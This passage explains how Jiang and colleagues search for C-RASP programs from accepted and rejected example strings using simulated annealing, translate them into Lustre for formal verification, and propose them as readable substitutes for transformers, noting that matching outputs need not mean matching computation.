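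Jiang and colleagues search for a program using examples of strings it should accept or reject. Their search method, simulated annealing, makes small random changes to a candidate program and usually keeps those that improve it, but sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck. They also translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, so that standard verification tools can check the program. These tools can try to prove a property for inputs of every length, whereas the solver checks of Transformer Programs covered one length at a time. The tools can't always succeed, because no algorithm can settle such questions for every C-RASP program.

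Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each of Jiang and colleagues' benchmarks, while training a transformer on some of the same tasks could take several hours. They propose these programs as readable substitutes for transformers. But the search uses only examples, not a network's internals, so a program that gives the same answers as a transformer may compute them differently.
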